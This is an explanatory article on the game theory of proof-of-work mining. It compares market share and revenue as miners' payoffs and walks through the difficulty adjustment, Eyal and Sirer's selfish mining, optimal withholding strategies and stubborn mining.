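# Market share or revenue: what proof-of-work miners are assumed to maximise, and how it changes their strategy

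## How does a proof-of-work miner earn money?

Proof-of-work mining lets Bitcoin and several other digital currencies keep one agreed record of payments without a bank in charge. People and firms called miners run computers that race to solve a puzzle. The first miner to solve it adds the next batch of payments to the record and collects newly created coins. Bitcoin's inventor, Nakamoto, hoped in *Bitcoin* (2008) that this reward would also keep miners honest, since even a very powerful miner ought to earn more by following the rules than by undermining them.

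Game theorists have since asked whether a miner who cares only about money would follow the rules. Their answers depend on how they measure the miner's earnings. Some models use its share of the blocks that end up in the record, and others use its income per unit of time. Because of how mining works, a strategy can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### The race to find a block

The record is a chain of blocks. Each block holds a few thousand payments, a reference to the block before it, and the address that receives the reward. To make a block valid, a miner must find a number (the nonce) that brings the hash of the block's header below a threshold. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random, and changing one digit of the input changes the output unpredictably. Nobody knows a better method than trying one nonce after another, though anyone can check a solution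 with a single computation. The header includes the hash of the preceding block, so a miner must choose which block to build on before searching, and a solution found for one predecessor is useless for another.

Each try has the same tiny chance of finding a block, so a miner who has searched for an hour without luck is no closer to a block than one who has just begun. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2020), in *The mathematics of Bitcoin*, derive from this property that waiting times follow an exponential distribution, in which a miner who finds λ blocks per minute on average is still searching after t minutes with probability e^(−λt). Bitcoin aims for an average of one block every ten minutes across the whole network, but single waits vary widely. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026) reports a gap of 98 minutes and 19 seconds before one block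 in November 2026. With a ten-minute mean, a gap at least that long has a probability of about one in 18,600. The chain grows by about 52,000 blocks a year, so chance alone should produce two or three such gaps annually.

Now let one miner compute h hashes per second and everyone else together h′, and suppose that a block takes Δ hashes on average. The miner then finds blocks at rate λ = h/Δ and the others at rate λ′ = h′/Δ. To win the race at time t, the miner must find a block at that moment while the others are still searching. Adding up over all possible times gives

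P(miner wins) = ∫ λe^(−λt) · e^(−λ′t) dt = λ/(λ + λ′) = h/(h + h′).

The difficulty Δ cancels, leaving the miner's fraction of all mining computation, its *hash power share* α. A *turn* is the interval between one block being found, by anyone, and the next. The miner wins each turn with probability α, regardless of who won the last one or which blocks the various parties are trying to extend. Failed attempts don't bring a miner closer to finding a block, so it loses no progress when it switches to building on a different one. Most of the strategies in the literature rely on this.

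A single machine has such a small α that its owner could wait years to mine a block. Miners therefore join pools, which share out the rewards. Eyal and Sirer (2013) observe in *Majority is not Enough* that pooling makes a member's income steadier without changing its expected value. Game-theoretic models usually treat a whole pool as one miner. Counting each pool this way, Barucca, Campajola and Xu (2024) found around 35 active miners in *How the interplay between power concentration, competition, and propagation*, the largest with about 35% of the blocks.

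### Which blocks pay

Sometimes two miners extend the same block, and the chain forks into two branches. Under Nakamoto's longest-chain rule, miners work on the longest chain they know of. If two chains are equally long, they stay with the one that reached them first until the other becomes longer. Strictly, the rule favours the chain that took the most work to build, which is nearly always the longest. A block that stays on the chain everyone ends up using is an *accepted block*. A valid block on a losing branch is an *orphaned block*, which Bitcoin's developer guide calls a stale block.

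Accidental forks happen because a new block takes time to spread, about two seconds to reach 90% of the network according to Barucca and colleagues. If a rival miner solves the puzzle in that time, the chain forks. They approximate the frequency of forks as the propagation time divided by the average time between blocks, multiplied by 1 − H, where H is the sum of the miners' squared shares of hash power. Concentrated mining therefore produces fewer accidental forks, because a miner does not race against itself. In 2013 Eyal and Sirer put the rate at about one fork per 60 blocks, but forks are now much rarer.

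Forks in which both branches reach a length of two are rarer still, but the pseudonymous network observer b10c (2026) documented one that occurred on 23 March 2026 in *Two block reorg at height 941880*. The pool AntPool found a block, and about two minutes later another pool, ViaBTC, found a block on top of it. The largest pool, Foundry, had its own blocks at both heights. When Foundry found a third, its branch became the longer one, so the blocks of AntPool and ViaBTC dropped out of the record and earned those pools nothing. Contributors to the discussion disagreed over whether Foundry had deliberately held back its first two blocks or had been slow to spread them.

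A miner earns money through a payment written into each block it finds, made up of newly created coins, called the subsidy, and the fees users attach to their transactions. If the block is dropped from the blockchain, the miner loses the payment. Bitcoin's subsidy began at 50 bitcoins in 2009, halves every 210,000 blocks and is now 3.125. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports 38.69 bitcoins in fees over 2,016 blocks in November 2026, against 6,300 bitcoins of subsidy. Fees added only 0.61% to the subsidy, so all blocks are currently worth almost the same amount, and most models set the reward for every accepted block to 1.

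A miner must wait for 100 further blocks before spending its reward, by which time a reversal of the block that paid it is practically impossible. Nakamoto modelled this as a gambler's ruin problem, in which a branch that has a minority share α of the hash power and is z blocks behind ever catches up with probability (α/(1 − α))^z. For a miner with 10% of the hash power who is six blocks behind, this probability is about two in a million.

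### The difficulty adjustment

If more machines join the race, blocks come faster, and without a correction new coins would come faster too. Bitcoin's correction works in *epochs* of 2,016 accepted blocks. At the end of an epoch every computer on the network reads off, from the timestamps in the blocks, how many seconds the epoch took. It compares this figure with 1,209,600 seconds, which is two weeks, or 2,016 times ten minutes. It then rescales the puzzle for the next epoch:

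new difficulty = old difficulty × 1,209,600 / elapsed seconds.

According to *Block Chain*, a chapter of the developer guide, a single adjustment can at most quadruple the difficulty or cut it to a quarter.

Two recent epochs show the rule at work. The one that ended on 14 November 2026 took 15.4 days, and difficulty fell by 9.13%. The next took 13.0 days, and difficulty rose by 7.61%. Hash power must have changed, because luck can explain little of this variation. An epoch's length is the sum of 2,016 independent waits, so with constant hash power and the right difficulty its standard deviation is only seven or eight hours. During the slow epoch the price of a bitcoin fell from $81,287 to $64,115, and presumably some miners switched machines off. After the second adjustment, a machine of given speed could expect 7.08% fewer bitcoins a day, because each block took 7.61% more hashes.

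The difficulty formula counts only accepted blocks, not orphans, towards its 2,016, and this detail matters most for mining strategy. Suppose total hash power is constant, the difficulty is exactly right, and a miner's strategy begins to orphan one block in ten. Miners must now find 2,240 blocks to get 2,016 accepted ones. At ten minutes each, this takes about 15.6 days, and the formula lowers the difficulty by a tenth, as if a tenth of the machines had left, although none have. From then on miners find a block every nine minutes, one in ten is orphaned, and accepted blocks arrive every ten minutes as intended. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2022), in *Block withholding resilience*, regard this as a plain error in how the protocol estimates hash power, and identify it as the weakness that hidden blocks exploit.

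### What mining costs

A miner pays for electricity, equipment and staff by the hour. Its machines run the same calculation whatever it does with the blocks they find, and finding a block takes as much electricity whether the block is accepted or orphaned. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018), in *On Profitability of Selfish Mining*, conclude that any two strategies that keep the same machines running cost the same per unit of time. A miner can therefore rank these strategies by income alone.

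Running costs matter once a miner can vary the number of machines. In the equilibrium model of *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021), a miner takes part only if the total reward divided by the total hash power exceeds its own cost per unit of hash power. According to figures in EconoTimes, a petahash per second (10^15 hashes each second) earned $29.36 a day on 23 November 2026. An operator whose running costs for that hash power were higher would have done better to stop. Some seem to have stopped, since the network's hash power was 8% lower than a year earlier.

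### Mining as a game

*Blockchain Mining Games* (2016) reduces a miner's decisions to which block to extend and when to release a block it has found. In *The Convergence Rates of Blockchain Mining Games* (2021), Jofré, Pardo and colleagues model mining as a series of turns. In each turn, the miners race to find a block, and the winner adds it to its private copy of the tree of blocks. All miners then decide how much of their private trees to reveal, and each chooses a block to work on in the next race. Miners also decide how many machines to run and when, but Jofré and colleagues leave this out by holding everyone's computing capacity fixed.

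*Honest mining* means extending the longest public chain and publishing every block at once. "Honest" here is a technical term for following the protocol, and both of these papers call this the Frontier strategy. A miner can deviate by delaying publication or by extending a different block. *Withholding* means keeping a found block secret for a time, as in selfish mining, the best-known attack in this literature. *Open forking* means publishing every block immediately but building on an earlier block, in the hope that the miner's own branch will overtake the one that others are extending.

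Grunspan and Pérez-Marco give a small example of withholding, a strategy they call "1+2". Suppose a miner finds a block, then somebody else does, then the miner finds another. If the miner is honest, all three blocks join the chain and two of them are the miner's. If it instead hides its first block and keeps building on it, the others extend the old end of the public chain and find a block there. The miner then finds its second block and publishes both as the longer branch. The other block is orphaned, so only two blocks join the chain, both of them the miner's.

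The miner has run the same machines for the same time and collected the same two rewards as an honest miner would have. But it now owns all of the accepted blocks instead of two thirds of them, and only two of the three blocks found will count towards the next difficulty adjustment. The miner also took a risk, because if the others had won the third turn as well, their branch would have been longer and the miner would have lost a reward that it would have kept by mining honestly. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what the miner is trying to maximise.

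## How are market share and revenue defined, and when do they agree?

A model that compares strategies such as "1+2" with honest mining over many turns can measure the miner's results by market share or revenue. Market share is the miner's accepted blocks divided by everyone's accepted blocks. Revenue is the miner's accepted blocks divided by the number of turns or by elapsed time.

### Market share and profit per turn

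Jofré and colleagues define a payoff of each kind inside one model, which makes them easy to compare. Let rₖ be the number of the miner's blocks that become accepted in turn k, and aₖ the number of all miners' blocks that do. Either number can be zero in one turn and five in another, because a fork may leave several blocks in dispute and then settle them together. *Market share* is the long-run ratio of the two totals:

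G = limit, as n grows, of the expected value of (r₁ + … + rₙ) / (a₁ + … + aₙ).

*Chain growth* is the number of accepted blocks per turn:

D = limit, as n grows, of the expected value of (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n.

If everyone mines honestly, each turn adds one block to the chain, so D = 1 and each miner's G equals its hash power share α. Orphaned blocks reduce D below 1.

Eyal and Sirer call G the expected relative revenue and often shorten this to "revenue", which can cause confusion. *Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses "relative revenue" for G and "absolute revenue" for accepted blocks per unit of time. Some authors use the orphan rate, 1 − D, instead of D, and others use 1/D, the number of blocks miners find for each one accepted.

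The other payoff in Jofré and colleagues' model subtracts costs. If the miner spends c per unit of time, measured in block rewards, and turn k lasts τₖ, the payoff is the long-run average per turn of rₖ − cτₖ. They call this a revenue, but "profit per turn" is a better name because it is net of costs, and "revenue per turn" can then mean income alone.

They prove that profit per turn equals D(G − cT), where T is the target time per accepted block. Over n turns, the chain grows by about Dn blocks and the miner owns a fraction G of them, so it earns GDn rewards. The difficulty adjustment keeps the average time per accepted block at T, so the n turns take DnT of clock time and cost the miner cDnT. Subtracting the cost and dividing by n gives D(G − cT).

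### How share can rise while revenue per turn falls

Suppose that a fraction x of the miner's own blocks end up orphaned, and a fraction y of everyone else's. Per turn, the miner then has α(1 − x) accepted blocks and the others have (1 − α)(1 − y), so

GD = α(1 − x) and G = α(1 − x) / [α(1 − x) + (1 − α)(1 − y)].

The first expression cannot exceed α, because a miner earns no rewards for blocks it did not find. The second exceeds α whenever y is larger than x. A miner can therefore gain market share by sacrificing some of its own blocks, as long as the others lose a larger proportion of theirs.

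Over 100 turns, a miner with α = 0.45 finds 45 blocks on average and the others find 55. Suppose its strategy causes so many forks that only 80 blocks are accepted, 40 of them its own. The miner has lost 11% of its blocks and the others 27% of theirs. Its market share is 40/80 = 0.50 and its revenue per turn is 40/100 = 0.40, whereas honest mining would have given 0.45 on both measures. Jofré and colleagues describe such miners as getting "a bigger portion of a smaller cake".

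The gap between the two measures is limited. *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (2015) proves that a miner facing honest opponents cannot push its share above α/(1 − α). To displace the others' blocks, the miner must publish a longer branch, so it needs at least one block of its own for each block it displaces. For α = 0.45, the ceiling is about 0.82. Of every 100 blocks found, a miner that reached this ceiling would keep all 45 of its own and displace 45 of the other 55. Its revenue per turn would be 0.45, the same as from honest mining.

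### From turns to clock time

Miners' costs build up over time, so they care about revenue per hour. Revenue per hour is revenue per turn divided by the length of a turn, which depends on whether the difficulty has adjusted to the strategy.

If the miner begins to deviate when the difficulty is right for honest mining, a turn at first still lasts T on average, and the miner earns GD/T per unit of time. Because the difficulty formula doesn't count orphans, the next adjustment cuts the difficulty to D times its old value, and a turn then lasts only DT. The miner still earns GD per turn, which is now GD/(DT) = G/T per unit of time, because the chain growth D cancels.

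The table applies the formulas to the 100-block example, with T = 10 minutes.

| Measure | Length of a turn | Formula | Honest mining | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per turn | any | GD | 0.45 blocks | 0.40 blocks |
| Revenue per unit of time, before the difficulty adjusts | T | GD/T | 2.70 blocks an hour | 2.40 blocks an hour |
| Revenue per unit of time, after the difficulty adjusts | DT | G/T | 2.70 blocks an hour | 3.00 blocks an hour |

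Jofré and colleagues conflate two of these rates. They define their payoff per turn but introduce it as revenue "per time unit". The two are equivalent only if a turn lasts equally long under every strategy, and in their model the turn length they derive, DT, varies with the strategy. From a case study of open forking, they conclude that miners should decide by revenue per turn. In the example above, a miner with negligible costs who took that advice would choose honest mining and give up 0.30 blocks an hour for as long as it stayed in business.

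Costs narrow the disagreement. Profit per turn is profit per unit of time multiplied by the length of a turn, and deviation shortens the turn, so each turn also costs less. In the example, profit per turn is 0.8 × (0.50 − cT) for the deviation and 0.45 − cT for honest mining, so the deviation earns more per turn once cT exceeds 0.25, or 56% of an honest miner's income. Jofré and colleagues roughly estimate costs at only about 5% of income, assuming a bitcoin price of $47,000 and electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour. But a miner close to breaking even has costs close to 100% of income, so even profit per turn favours the deviation.

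Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2024), in *Three variations of Heads or Tails Game for Bitcoin*, explain the role of the difficulty as a change in the price of a gamble. A miner that deviates gives up the α blocks it could have expected from every ten minutes of honest mining, so they treat α as a fee for ten minutes of play. Before the difficulty adjusts, ten minutes pass on average each time anybody finds a block, so the miner in the example pays for all 100 blocks and its net result is 40 − 0.45 × 100 = −5. After the adjustment, ten minutes pass on average each time the chain grows by a block, so the miner no longer pays for the 20 orphaned blocks and its net result is 40 − 0.45 × 80 = +4. In their view, profit per unit of time is the only measure that makes economic sense, and earlier authors had used market share without justifying it.

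### When the two payoffs rank strategies alike

Much of the literature nonetheless uses market share, and there is a good argument for doing so. Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg (2025), in *Selfish mining under general stochastic rewards*, state it briefly: maximising the percentage of blocks is equivalent to maximising profit per unit of time, because the difficulty adjustment fixes the total block reward issued per unit of time. A miner's revenue per unit of time is its share multiplied by that total. If no strategy can change the total, the strategy with the largest share also earns the most. The equivalence therefore rests on several conditions, most of which keep the total fixed:

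- Every accepted block pays the same. When fees make some blocks worth more than others, a count of blocks no longer measures income.
- Total hash power is constant. If machines keep arriving, epochs run short whatever the miner does, and its own α shrinks. If the miner idles some of its machines, its costs change along with its share.
- The difficulty rule ignores orphaned blocks. If the rule counted them, a turn would always last T, and the miner would earn GD/T for good.
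- The miner keeps to one strategy. If its behaviour changes from one epoch to the next, the difficulty is always adjusted to what it did last time.
- The horizon is long enough for the income after the adjustment to outweigh the loss before it.

The condition on rewards is slightly stricter than necessary. Bahrani and colleagues point out that the total also stays fixed if fees arrive at a steady rate and wait until some block collects them, provided that share means share of rewards rather than of blocks. The total does vary if a block's reward grows faster or slower than in proportion to the time since the previous block, because it then depends on the lengths of the individual gaps between blocks.

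The assumption of constant hash power is harder to defend, because the deviation gives other miners a reason to leave. In the example, the others' revenue after the adjustment drops from 0.55 to 0.50 blocks every ten minutes, about 9%, while their costs stay the same. Some of those with thin margins would switch off, and the deviating miner's α would rise even if it bought no new machines. In *Incentive Attacks in BTC*, Doger and Ulukus (2025) criticise long-run arguments that leave out this freedom to quit.

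Doger and Ulukus also observe that if behaviour changes regularly between epochs, no epoch lasts the intended two weeks. Suppose the miner in the example alternates, deviating in one epoch and mining honestly in the next. Each deviating epoch starts with the difficulty left by an honest one and lasts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the intended length. Each honest epoch inherits the lowered difficulty and lasts 0.8 times the intended length, so the pair takes 2.05 standard epochs instead of 2. The miner's share over the pair is (0.50 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475, but its revenue is 0.95/2.05, or about 0.463 blocks per ten minutes. Alternating can also raise share while lowering revenue. If the deviating epochs yielded a share of only 0.46, with the same number of orphans, the overall share would be 0.455 and revenue about 0.444, compared with 0.45 for both under honest mining.

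Such swings never increase the miner's long-run revenue. An epoch's length, relative to two weeks, is the previous epoch's chain growth divided by the current epoch's. Over a long series these ratios multiply to roughly 1, and positive numbers whose product is 1 have an average of at least 1, so epochs last at least two weeks on average. With equal rewards and constant hash power, long-run revenue per unit of time is therefore at most G/T.

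The length of the horizon matters because the loss comes first. Following Doger and Ulukus's method, the first epoch of the example lasts 17.5 days instead of 14. The miner earns 1,008 blocks in it, against the 1,134 that honest mining would have paid over the same 17.5 days, a shortfall of 126. Each later epoch lasts two weeks and brings a gain of about 101 blocks. The miner draws level after 35 days. More generally, its average revenue per unit of time over the first N epochs is

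(G/T) × N / (N − 1 + 1/D).

This equals GD/T when N = 1 and approaches G/T as N grows. In the example, it is 0.40 blocks per ten minutes over one epoch, 0.444 over two, 0.462 over three and 0.495 over 26 (about a year).

A selfish miner with 45% of the hash power recovers its initial loss unusually fast. Bai and colleagues prove that absolute and relative revenue converge over a long enough period, but this can take a very long time. For two selfish miners with 22% of the hash power each, they calculate that the strategy becomes profitable only after 51 difficulty adjustments, or 714 days. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) notes that Monero, another proof-of-work currency, updates its difficulty frequently from a sliding window of recent blocks, so an attacker there may face a shorter period of reduced income than in Bitcoin. Bahrani and colleagues start counting revenue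 after the difficulty has settled, which is reasonable for finding the best long-run strategy but omits the initial loss.

A strategy may take a long time to reach its long-run averages. Jofré and colleagues construct an open-forking strategy, for a miner with 80% of the hash power, that needs at least ¼ × (5/4)^d turns to settle into its long-run pattern, where d is the number of blocks that must follow a block to make it final. With d = 100, as for Bitcoin's mining rewards, that is more than a billion turns. Strategies that give up sooner settle much faster. For example, a miner with 23% of the hash power that accepts being at most three blocks behind comes close to its long-run pattern within 10,000 turns, or about 70 days. If settling takes longer than the roughly four years between subsidy halvings, the assumption of a fixed reward no longer holds.

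### Is the number of blocks arbitrary?

Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz (2026), in *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining*, defend market share without relying on the difficulty adjustment. They argue that a miner should care about its fraction of the blocks because the number of blocks is arbitrary. A change to the protocol could rescale that number, much as a stock split rescales the number of shares in a company, and leave everyone as well off as before. An earlier version, *Inertial Mining*, makes the same comparison with company shares.

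The analogy holds for a real change of units. If Bitcoin produced a block every five minutes and halved the reward per block, each miner would find twice as many blocks for the same income, and a payoff that counted blocks would wrongly show a gain. Market share would correctly stay the same, but so would revenue per hour, measured in what the coins can buy. The argument is therefore a reason not to count blocks without regard to their value, but not a reason to prefer market share to revenue.

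The stock-split analogy also fails to describe what a deviating miner does. A stock split multiplies every existing holding by the same factor, whereas orphaning blocks reduces only the flow of new coins. By Bitcoin's subsidy schedule, about 20.1 million bitcoins existed in November 2026. In the first two weeks of the example, the deviation would reduce new issuance by about 1,260 bitcoins, or 0.006% of that supply. If the total value of all bitcoins stayed the same, each coin would be worth roughly 0.006% more, while the miner's income in coins fell by 11%. The miner would be poorer even though its share had risen. Share tracks income only once the difficulty adjustment returns the issuance of new coins to its old rate.

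Mueller-Frank and colleagues make a stronger argument by assuming that miners are long-lived. They note that mining involves large fixed costs and that companies do most of it. A company that expects to mine for years could reasonably accept the example's 35 days of losses. But their payoff assumes more than patience, because it is a limit that nothing before any given date can affect. Even a century of losses would not change it. They expect similar results if miners discount future income, but they do not prove this.

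The choice of payoff does little harm to their main result. They propose a rule under which miners leave their current branch only for one several blocks longer, and prove that no deviation raises a miner's expected share above α if no miner has half the hash power and the required lead is large enough. Since long-run revenue per unit of time cannot exceed G/T when rewards are equal and hash power is constant, no deviation can raise long-run revenue either. However, a proof that a strategy raises market share establishes a gain in revenue only if the remaining conditions also hold.

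## Why does selfish mining raise a miner's market share?

Eyal and Sirer introduced selfish mining in 2013, and most later papers adopted both their strategy and their payoff, the market share G. Eyal and Sirer justify this payoff by the difficulty adjustment, which eventually makes a pool's income per unit of time proportional to its share. They don't account for the period before the adjustment, when Grunspan and Pérez-Marco prove that selfish mining usually earns less than honest mining.

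### The strategy, state by state

In the model, one selfish miner (or pool) controls a share α of the hash power, with α below one half, and honest miners control the rest. Published blocks reach everyone almost instantly. The selfish miner keeps a private chain and decides what to publish based on its *lead*, which is how many blocks longer the private chain is than the public one.

When the selfish miner's lead is 0, everyone works on the same block. If an honest miner finds the next block, everyone moves on to it and nobody has wasted any work. If the selfish miner finds it, it keeps the block secret and its lead becomes 1.

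When the selfish miner has a lead of 1, the honest miners are still trying to extend a block that it has already extended. If the selfish miner finds another block, its lead grows to 2. If an honest miner finds one, the public chain catches up, and the selfish miner immediately publishes its hidden block to compete with the honest one.

The resulting tie lasts a single turn, because the next block makes one branch longer. The selfish miner works on its own branch. A fraction γ of the honest hash power, the *tie-breaking fraction*, also works on the selfish miner's block, typically because that block reached those miners first. The rest works on the honest block. The tie can end in three ways:

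- With probability α, the selfish miner finds the next block. It gets two accepted blocks, and the honest block drops out.
- With probability γ(1 − α), an honest miner extends the selfish miner's block. Each side gets one accepted block, and the honest block from the tie drops out.
- With probability (1 − γ)(1 − α), an honest miner extends the honest block. The honest miners get two accepted blocks, and the selfish miner loses the one it had hidden.

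With a lead of 2, the selfish miner can no longer lose its hidden blocks. If an honest miner finds a block, the selfish miner publishes both of its own. These form the longer branch, so everyone switches to it and the honest block is wasted.

When the selfish miner leads by 3 or more blocks, it publishes one block each time the honest miners find one and keeps the rest hidden. The honest block will not end up in the main chain, because the selfish miner already has a longer hidden branch. The honest miners have more hash power, so the lead eventually shrinks to 2. When they find the next block, the selfish miner publishes all its remaining hidden blocks.

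The selfish miner therefore risks at most one block at a time, and only when another miner finds a block while its lead is 1. The honest miners lose every block they find while the lead is 2 or more, and they also lose some of the ties.

### From the strategy to a formula

The lead follows a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. Counting how often the process enters and leaves each state gives its long-run behaviour. Let p₀ be the fraction of turns that begin with a lead of 0. A lead of 1 arises only when the selfish miner finds a block at lead 0, so it occurs in a fraction αp₀ of turns. A tie arises only when an honest miner finds a block at lead 1, so it occurs in a fraction α(1 − α)p₀. Each longer lead is α/(1 − α) times as common as the lead one block shorter, because the lead must rise past any given level as often as it falls back. The fractions must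 add up to 1, which determines p₀.

| State at the start of a turn | Fraction of turns | For α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead 0 | p₀ = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α² + 2α³) | 41.0% |
| Lead 1 | αp₀ | 16.4% |
| Tie | α(1 − α)p₀ | 9.8% |
| Lead 2 or more | α²p₀/(1 − 2α) | 32.8% |

Every tie produces exactly one orphan, and so does every honest block found while the selfish miner is 2 or more blocks ahead. With α = 0.4, 29.5 of every 100 blocks are orphaned, so chain growth D is 0.705. Neither figure depends on γ, which affects only whose block is orphaned in a tie.

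Suppose that γ = 0, so that the honest miners never help the selfish miner in a tie. Of every 100 blocks, the selfish miner finds 40 and loses 5.9, or 15% of them. The honest miners find 60 and lose 23.6, or 39%. The selfish miner ends up with 34.1 of 70.5 accepted blocks, a market share of 0.484. For general α and γ, Eyal and Sirer obtain

G = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)].

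As before, the selfish miner gains share if it loses a smaller proportion of its blocks than the others do. From the table, the two proportions are

selfish miner: (1 − γ)(1 − α)²p₀

honest miners: [α(α + γ(1 − α)) + α²/(1 − 2α)]p₀.

Requiring the first to be smaller simplifies to 1 − 3α < γ(1 − 2α), which gives Eyal and Sirer's threshold:

α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

If γ = 0, selfish mining raises a miner's share only if the miner has more than 1/3 of the hash power. If γ = 1/2, the threshold is 1/4. If γ = 1, the threshold is zero, because the hidden block always wins the tie and the miner risks nothing by hiding it. Eyal and Sirer simulated 1,000 miners with equal hash power, some of them in a selfish pool, and the results matched the formula.

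### How large is γ?

The threshold depends heavily on how quickly the selfish miner can spread its block once a rival block appears, because Bitcoin's rules tell miners to stay with the block they received first. Eyal and Sirer argue that a pool could overcome the apparent disadvantage of replying late by filling the network with nodes that do no mining. These nodes would detect a rival block, refuse to pass it on and spread the pool's block instead, which could bring γ close to 1.

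*Stubborn Mining* (Nayak, Kumar and colleagues) estimates γ from the distribution of hash power in May 2015, when the largest pool had 21%. If that pool could win every race between other miners, except within a single large pool, γ would be 0.92. If the large pools were well connected to one another, and the pool won only the races between them and smaller miners, γ would be 0.45. By Eyal and Sirer's formula, the threshold is about 7% in the first case and 26% in the second, so the pool would gain share only in the first case and would lose it in the second. Both estimates are for a determined attacker on the 2015 network.

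### Would a selfish pool keep growing?

Eyal and Sirer conclude from the share formula that a selfish pool above the threshold would grow until it had a majority and controlled the currency. In that range, G rises faster than α, so each member earns more as the pool grows. Other miners would therefore want to join, and the members would want to admit them.

This argument depends less on the difficulty adjustment than it may seem to, because a miner choosing between pools compares what each pays per unit of hash power, and the difficulty affects both equally. In the example with α = 0.4 and γ = 0, the selfish pool earns 0.85 blocks per unit of hash power per turn before the adjustment, and the honest miners earn 0.61. After the adjustment the figures are 1.21 and 0.86. The selfish pool pays about 40% more than its rivals in both periods, although in the first its members earn less than they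 did under honest mining. Market share is therefore the right payoff for a miner that will mine anyway and only has to decide where, but it can mislead the pool's manager, who has to decide whether to start withholding blocks. Eyal and Sirer allow that some miners may refuse to join out of a sense of fairness or to protect the currency, but they expect such miners to be few.

### Finding the strategy with the largest share

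Selfish mining is one way to withhold blocks, and a miner might do better with another. *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* searches for the strategy that maximises market share when everyone else is honest. It describes the situation by the length of the miner's secret branch, the length of the honest branch since the fork, and whether the miner can still force a tie. After each block, the miner can give up its branch and adopt the honest one, publish enough blocks to override the honest branch, publish just enough to match it, or wait.

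The miner's problem is nearly a Markov decision process, the standard model for a series of choices under uncertainty. The usual methods for solving one find the strategy with the highest average reward per step. They need a reward for each step, but market share is a ratio and doesn't provide one. For example, orphaning an honest block gives the miner no block of its own, yet it raises the miner's share by an amount that depends on all the blocks accepted so far.

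The solution is to guess the best attainable share, ρ, and use it to put a price on each block. The miner scores 1 − ρ for each of its own accepted blocks and −ρ for each accepted block of anyone else. A strategy with market share G and chain growth D gains GD accepted blocks per turn and leaves the others (1 − G)D, so its average score is

(1 − ρ)GD − ρ(1 − G)D = D(G − ρ).

A strategy's score is positive if its share exceeds the guess ρ and negative if it falls short. An ordinary solver can find the strategy with the highest average score. If that score is positive, the guess was too low, and if it is negative, the guess was too high. The algorithm halves the range of possible values each time until the highest score is practically zero. The guess then equals the largest attainable share, and the strategy with that score is optimal.

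In the example with α = 0.4 and γ = 0, a guess of 0.40 gives honest mining a score of 0 and selfish mining a score of 0.059, so the best share must be higher than 0.40. A guess of 0.50 gives honest mining −0.100 and selfish mining −0.011, so neither strategy reaches a share of 0.50. If these were the only two strategies, the search would converge to 0.484, selfish mining's share.

The score D(G − ρ) has the same form as profit per turn, D(G − cT), with the guess ρ in place of the miner's cost per accepted block, cT. In Jofré and colleagues' model, the strategy that maximises market share therefore also maximises profit per turn for a miner whose costs are so high that its best strategy only just breaks even. A miner with lower costs loses more from each block it sacrifices, so it is more cautious when it maximises profit per turn than when it maximises market share.

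The solver can handle only a finite number of states, so the algorithm caps the length of the branches. It computes a lower estimate of the best share by making the miner give up at the cap, and an upper estimate by giving the miner a generous payment there. The true value lies between the two. The table compares strategies for γ = 0, and its column for the optimal strategy gives the lower estimate.

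| α | Selfish mining | Optimal strategy | Ceiling α/(1 − α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.337 | 0.500 |
| 0.35 | 0.367 | 0.371 | 0.538 |
| 0.40 | 0.484 | 0.489 | 0.667 |
| 0.45 | 0.652 | 0.669 | 0.818 |

The optimal strategy improves only slightly on selfish mining. The overestimate is close to the optimal column except for large miners, whose branches often reach the cap. At α = 0.45, the overestimate is 0.701. The optimal strategy achieves more than 1/3 at α = 1/3, so the threshold for γ = 0 is slightly below Eyal and Sirer's.

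The optimal strategy matches the honest branch more often than selfish mining does, instead of overriding it, and so uses fewer blocks to displace the same number of honest ones. It also keeps working on a branch that has fallen behind. With α = 0.35 and γ = 0, a miner with one block gives up only when the honest branch reaches three. A miner with four blocks continues when up to two blocks behind, because it would lose more by abandoning its branch. Working on a shorter branch violates the longest-chain rule, and *Blockchain Mining Games* examines when this is profitable even without secrecy.

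The best-known number from the paper is a threshold of 23.21%, which applies to a modified protocol. Eyal and Sirer had proposed that miners who see two equally long branches should choose between them at random. This would set γ to 1/2 and, they thought, protect the network against any selfish miner with less than 25% of the hash power. Under this rule, the optimal strategy raises a miner's share once the miner has more than 23.21%. Under Bitcoin's present rule with γ = 1/2, the threshold is 25%. The thresholds differ because half the honest miners would switch to the branch of a selfish miner who catches up from behind under the random rule, whereas at present they all stay with the branch they already had. Bai and colleagues are among those who quote 23.21% as the threshold for a single optimal miner without mentioning the modified rule.

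When blocks take time to spread, a miner of any size can beat honest mining. The delay causes accidental forks even among honest miners, and very occasionally one grows long. An honest miner with k − 1 blocks on one branch, against k on the other, would abandon its blocks. For large k, the miner does better to try to find two more blocks before anyone else finds one. The probability of success is small but does not shrink as k grows, while the number of blocks at stake increases. This deviation should raise revenue per turn as well as share, because it rescues blocks that the miner would otherwise lose. But a small miner would wait an extremely long time for such a fork, so this result is weak evidence about practical incentives.

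*Efficient MDP Analysis for Selfish-Mining in Blockchains* (Bar-Zur, Eyal and Tamar, 2020) speeds up the computation by replacing the search over ρ with a single decision process that ends at random. The ending is set so that the chain grows by about the same expected amount under every strategy, so the strategy that collects the most blocks before the end also has the largest share. The difficulty adjustment has a similar effect on real miners.

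### Stubborn mining

Nayak and colleagues independently found that selfish mining gives up too early, and they describe three simple ways to be more persistent:

- A *lead-stubborn* miner with a lead of 2 doesn't publish everything when an honest miner finds a block. It publishes a single block to create a tie and keeps the other hidden.
- An *equal-fork-stubborn* miner that finds the deciding block in a tie keeps it secret instead of publishing it.
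- A *trail-stubborn* miner carries on with its own branch after falling behind, up to a fixed number of blocks.

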